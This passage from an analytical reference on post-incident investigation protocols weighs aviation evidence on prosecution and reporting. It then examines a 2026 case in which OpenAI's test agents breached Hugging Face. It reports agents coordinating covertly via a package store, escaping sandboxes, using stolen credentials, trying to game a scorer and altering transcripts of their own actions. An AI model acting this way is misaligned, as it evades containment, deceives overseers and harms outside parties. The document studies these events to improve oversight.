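Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines whose accidents had led to judicial inquiries, one of which ended in a prosecution, and neither had seen a fall in reports that it could link to the legal action. He suggests that controllers may react more strongly because they meet many colleagues on each shift, so news of a prosecution travels faster. This is plausible but untested. The airline finding is particularly useful because it goes against the view his thesis supports, that prosecution reduces reporting, and because Sidney Dekker, a leading critic of prosecuting such errors, supervised the thesis.

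His interviews with 57 people also showed that many front-line staff didn't know their legal position and were willing to incriminate themselves to the police. One student instructor was appalled to learn that describing a collision honestly could lead to her arrest. The risk of prosecution can deter people from talking only if they know about it, so the honest warning that fairness requires may silence some witnesses.

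More recent evidence is mostly self-reported. In an online survey of 539 European pilots, 33% said they had failed to report safety information to their airline or had under-reported it. In an earlier Australian survey, the figure was 53%. European law formally protects just culture, but European and Australian airlines and pilots differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the gap to the law.

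These figures all cover routine reports, mostly of events in which nobody was hurt. A controller who stays silent about a near miss may never have to explain it, whereas an engineer whose agent has just deleted a company's data knows that somebody will ask about it. Fear of prosecution probably reduces routine reporting, by an unknown amount. None of these studies measures its effect on interviews after serious harm, which could be smaller or larger.

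### What victims are owed

Even if prosecution silences some witnesses, victims can reply that finding causes isn't the only thing that matters. The retailer's customers may have lost records they can't replace, and they have a claim to know who caused the loss and to see that person held accountable.

Dutch prosecutors take this view of smaller cases too. In an article for the country's prosecution service, Vermaas describes a pilot who flew too close to a glider airfield without paying enough attention. The prosecutor offered him a €1,000 settlement because she wanted to "instil the norm", and he accepted. Houtman thinks punishment does little to improve aviation safety, but accepts that police and prosecutors have a role in society that nobody can remove. He reports that after a military Hercules crashed at Eindhoven, a prosecution went ahead under the procedure for overruling prosecutors,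 and the court considered the case in society's interest.

The reply is persuasive when someone meant the harm or knowingly ignored an obvious danger. It is weaker in a case like Schiphol's, where the court recognised that the controllers had worked in poor conditions. The Dutch air traffic service argued that it should have been the defendant. Charging the service would have given the public a trial without singling out three people who had made mistakes at work, although managers might have had more reason to discourage reports.

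Protection and accountability can coexist, as they do in Denmark's law. The law protects people who report within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by substance abuse. Prosecutors can still pursue the worst cases with other evidence. In the invented case, if the manager did arrange the deletion, prosecutors could charge him using the settings history and his own messages, and leave the engineer's protected interview sealed.

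## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a good test of the protocol because the suspect changed. Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker to the police, and OpenAI then found that its own agents were responsible. Neither OpenAI nor its outside reviewers reported evidence that any person wanted the breach. The judgements below about which triggers would have fired are this reference's own, made by applying the model wording with hindsight. They aren't findings about anyone's conduct.

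### The breach and the response

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

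Signs of trouble had been appearing for weeks. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and by May 26 some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. However, on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

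The store crashed on July 4, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, kept its storage, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. Incident response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

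On July 8, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They found leaked Hugging Face credentials, and between July 11 and 13 they used them, along with weaknesses in the company's systems, to reach its production servers and copy private code.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used.

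OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21. It stopped the tests, shut down the family of models mainly responsible by July 23, and halted all training and use of the main model on July 25.

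On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, published a single joint report. OpenAI's account has therefore had one published outside check of this kind. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to "reports" from two independent research firms, but means this joint report.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the breach. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating AI developers across the industry. The FTC's investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

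### What the outside reviewers could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answered seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI about the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI chose the dates and added one of the questions, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes, as well as the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

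The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The reviewers say nothing important to their conclusions was removed without an explanation in the text. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their edits.

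The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks a thorough independent inquiry needs. OpenAI provided only part of it:

| Access METR wants | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model behind about 5% of the agents, but not the internal research model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with slightly over 90% of the relevant message-board activity |
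| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |

OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that they held only about 30% of the agents' activity. The reviewers asked for more, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set on the third visit. To test that set, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in it. That result is consistent with a true share of about 95% to almost 100%, so the final set probably left out few of the agents involved.

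The reviewers' description of their methods doesn't mention any promise to the nine researchers about how their answers could be used. OpenAI also read drafts before publication, so a researcher couldn't safely assume that an employer would never see a candid answer. The report attributes some information to unnamed researchers, which gives limited protection in a group of nine. None of this shows that anyone held back, and the reviewers describe the staff as forthcoming. But the reviewers asked mainly about the agents' behaviour, and a researcher might be less forthcoming about a colleague's decision to let a test continue.

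### What the agents seemed to want

About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could apparently have passed by submitting those answers.

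The evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI classifier labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The reviewers say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the labels closely. Agents that joined at other times may have had different motives.

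The classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that it had lied. Using it let them finish in six days, but an adversarial investigation should have a different company's model or human readers repeat at least a sample of the classification.

OpenAI's technical report gives a slightly different account, in which the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Both accounts may be partly right, since a transcript from another run could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. To help separate the motives, investigators could give agents the scorer's code at the start and see whether they still attacked. If the attacks stopped, the agents had probably wanted information about the scorer. The reviewers couldn't try this on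 the main model because OpenAI had locked it away.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason to continue. Another decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. The reviewers found a handful of agents that considered telling a human, but they found no agent that told one.

### Which triggers would have fired

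The table applies the protocol at three dates. "Staff" means an individual acting against the company's wishes.

| Possible source of intent | July 16: first disclosure | July 21: OpenAI names its agents | August 26: reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Open a track | Close it | Stays closed |
| Staff | No grounds | No grounds | No grounds |
| OpenAI as a company | Not yet a candidate | No track for intent; outside decider takes over | No track yet, but a written decision on what the company knew |
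| Model | Nobody knows which one | Open a track | Altered transcripts are a second reason |

By July 16, a person or an AI agent had used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems over a weekend. The obvious explanation was a human attacker using an AI agent, and the probability of intent would have exceeded any sensible threshold. Hugging Face was right to call the police, even though the suspicion later proved wrong.

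Under a firewall, the police could have had the attack logs, from which Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, but not interviews with the company's engineers. Hugging Face improved its alerts after the breach so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. An engineer might have been reluctant to explain how the old alerts worked if the police, or customers with a claim against the company, could read the answer.

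**July 21.** Closing the outsider track required a positive reason, and the technical evidence provided one by independently supporting OpenAI's account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Under the protocol, the outside decider would have sent the police the new evidence and left the decision to them.

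OpenAI said that its models had not acted with malicious intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had none. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account of the breach, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's view is good evidence about the agent's conduct because it rests on Hugging Face's own records. Neither man could see OpenAI's internal decisions, so their statements are weaker evidence that the company acted without malice.

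The company's track would still have stayed closed. The agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure too, and nobody has suggested what OpenAI would gain from the breach. A reasonable estimate of the probability that OpenAI intended the harm would be far below the 0.30 threshold used for a developer in the earlier example. But the outside decider should have made that estimate, because OpenAI employed the people running its inquiry.

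The inquiry should have opened the model's track. An agent can intend a break-in without malice if it breaks in to get something it wants. Under the definition of intention discussed earlier, the test is whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had already had the information they were looking for. Most probably would not have, so they intended to get in, even if they didn't intend to cause damage.

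Opening this track would have required OpenAI to give outside examiners its records of similar behaviour, including the message boards and internet access in May. These incidents were outside the scope of the actual review, which began eight days later.

The firewall would have mattered most for the responders who dealt with the June 27 alert. The alert, their notes and any messages they sent that day predate the inquiry, so investigators could have had them all. If the responders later explained why they thought the run didn't need to stop, that would be a protected statement. They may have thought so because agents in a hacking test often did strange things, or because nobody had told them about the events in May. A safety team needs to know which, because the remedies are different.

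OpenAI retained outside lawyers, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped them. Any privilege over that team's interviews would have belonged to OpenAI, not to the responders.

On August 26, the outside review revealed conduct on the protocol's list. Agents had altered records of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the reviewers examined. An agent would appear to run one command while running another, or its transcript would show a false result. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the trigger applies whatever the aim.

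The reviewers learned of the successful alterations only on their third visit, on August 15 and 16, when they had the fuller set of transcripts. The protocol would have given them 24 hours to notify the outside decider, who would then have had seven days to decide whether to open any other tracks. That process would have ended before the public knew about the alterations.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, and the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. There's no evidence that OpenAI knew of an error, so the false-report trigger wouldn't apply. The outside decider should still ask both sides to reconcile their accounts in writing, because investigators need to know which logs they can trust.

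The package store rebuilt on July 6 started without the old messages, but OpenAI says it preserved the old storage when it took the store offline. The rebuild therefore wouldn't meet the trigger for deleted records, though the custodian should check that the preserved copy contains the messages.

The hardest decision is whether to open a track on what OpenAI knew. In favour of opening one, staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and responders had recognised the message board by June 27, ten days before the tests resumed. Against it, OpenAI had blocked the route it knew about, the agents escaped through a different flaw, and the responsible leaders hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

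Recklessness would require that someone foresaw an attack on another company and accepted the risk, and these facts don't show that. On the published evidence, the adversarial track should stay closed, with the reasons given in writing. The decider should reconsider if records from May to July show that somebody warned of such an attack and a manager overruled them.

### Two gaps in the wording

If OpenAI had been using the protocol on June 27, the agents' behavior would not clearly have matched any of the conduct the protocol lists. The agents had gained administrator access and were using the package store as a route to other systems, but they had not, as far as the responders knew, altered an incident record, filed a false report, withheld data or ignored a stop order. The list leaves out the most obvious warning sign in this case, an AI system getting past the controls meant to contain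 it.

The list therefore needs another item: "got past a control meant to contain it, or entered a system it had no permission to use". It should cover only successful attempts, since agents in training and testing probably probe their surroundings too often for every failed attempt to be worth reporting. With this wording, the outside decider would have been notified, more than six weeks before the breach, of the internet access that an internal team noticed around May 26.

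OpenAI is also writing escalation triggers for attempts to get past boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and the defeat of another company's security. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is a false alarm. This default is good because nobody has to work out what the agent intended before stopping it. But the triggers lead to containment and an internal response, and don't make anyone outside OpenAI responsible for deciding whether the company itself needs investigating.

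The second gap is late notice. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. But in the Australian case described earlier, it discovered the June access in August and told the government 10 to 40 days later, depending on the exact date of discovery.

Evidence can be lost when notice comes late. Australia's government learned of the access on September 10, at least 72 days after it happened, so any logs that the agency kept for only 30 days would have been gone. Delay shouldn't automatically open an adversarial investigation, because a company may still be checking the facts or an email may have gone to the wrong place. The protocol should require the developer to tell the owner of an affected system within 72 hours of finding credible evidence, and should refer any longer delay to the outside decider for a written decision.

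### What the protocol would have changed

The largest change would have been in who set the terms of the outside review. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting reviewers in during its own investigation and for giving them more data when they asked, since it had no legal duty to do either. If an outside decider had already been in place, the review would have covered the events in May and June from the start. OpenAI could have asked for trade secrets to be withheld, but it would not have had the final say.

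The decider could also have arranged for examiners to run the main model. OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access after the breach, which was sensible for safety and preserved the evidence, but meant METR couldn't use it. An independent technician could have run a sealed copy on computers with no outside connection. OpenAI later created its own test and found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This suggests that the original test setup made the behaviour much more likely, but an outsider should repeat OpenAI's test, since the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

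Before each interview, the people who handled the early warnings would have learned in writing what OpenAI had promised and that neither a Senate committee nor the FTC was bound by that promise. Some might then have refused to talk.

It is less clear that the protocol would have prevented the breach. An outside decider who heard about the agents' internet access in May could have opened a track and asked for records, but the model wording gives the decider no power to stop a test. OpenAI might have resumed on July 7 anyway, believing it had fixed the problem. Preventing the attack would have required someone with authority over the tests to understand what the message board meant.

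The protocol also could not have settled what the agents intended in any sense that a criminal court would recognise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which describes behaviour rather than intent. Investigators with better access would learn more precisely what made the agents attack and what made them stop, but the agents still could not be defendants.

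If the inquiry had opened on July 20 and remained unresolved, the file would have gone to the outside decider on October 18, with a decision due by November 17. The decider would probably have found that no person deliberately caused harm. Regulators and courts would still have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care before July 7. They could use the alerts and messages from the weeks before that date, without the responders' protected statements.
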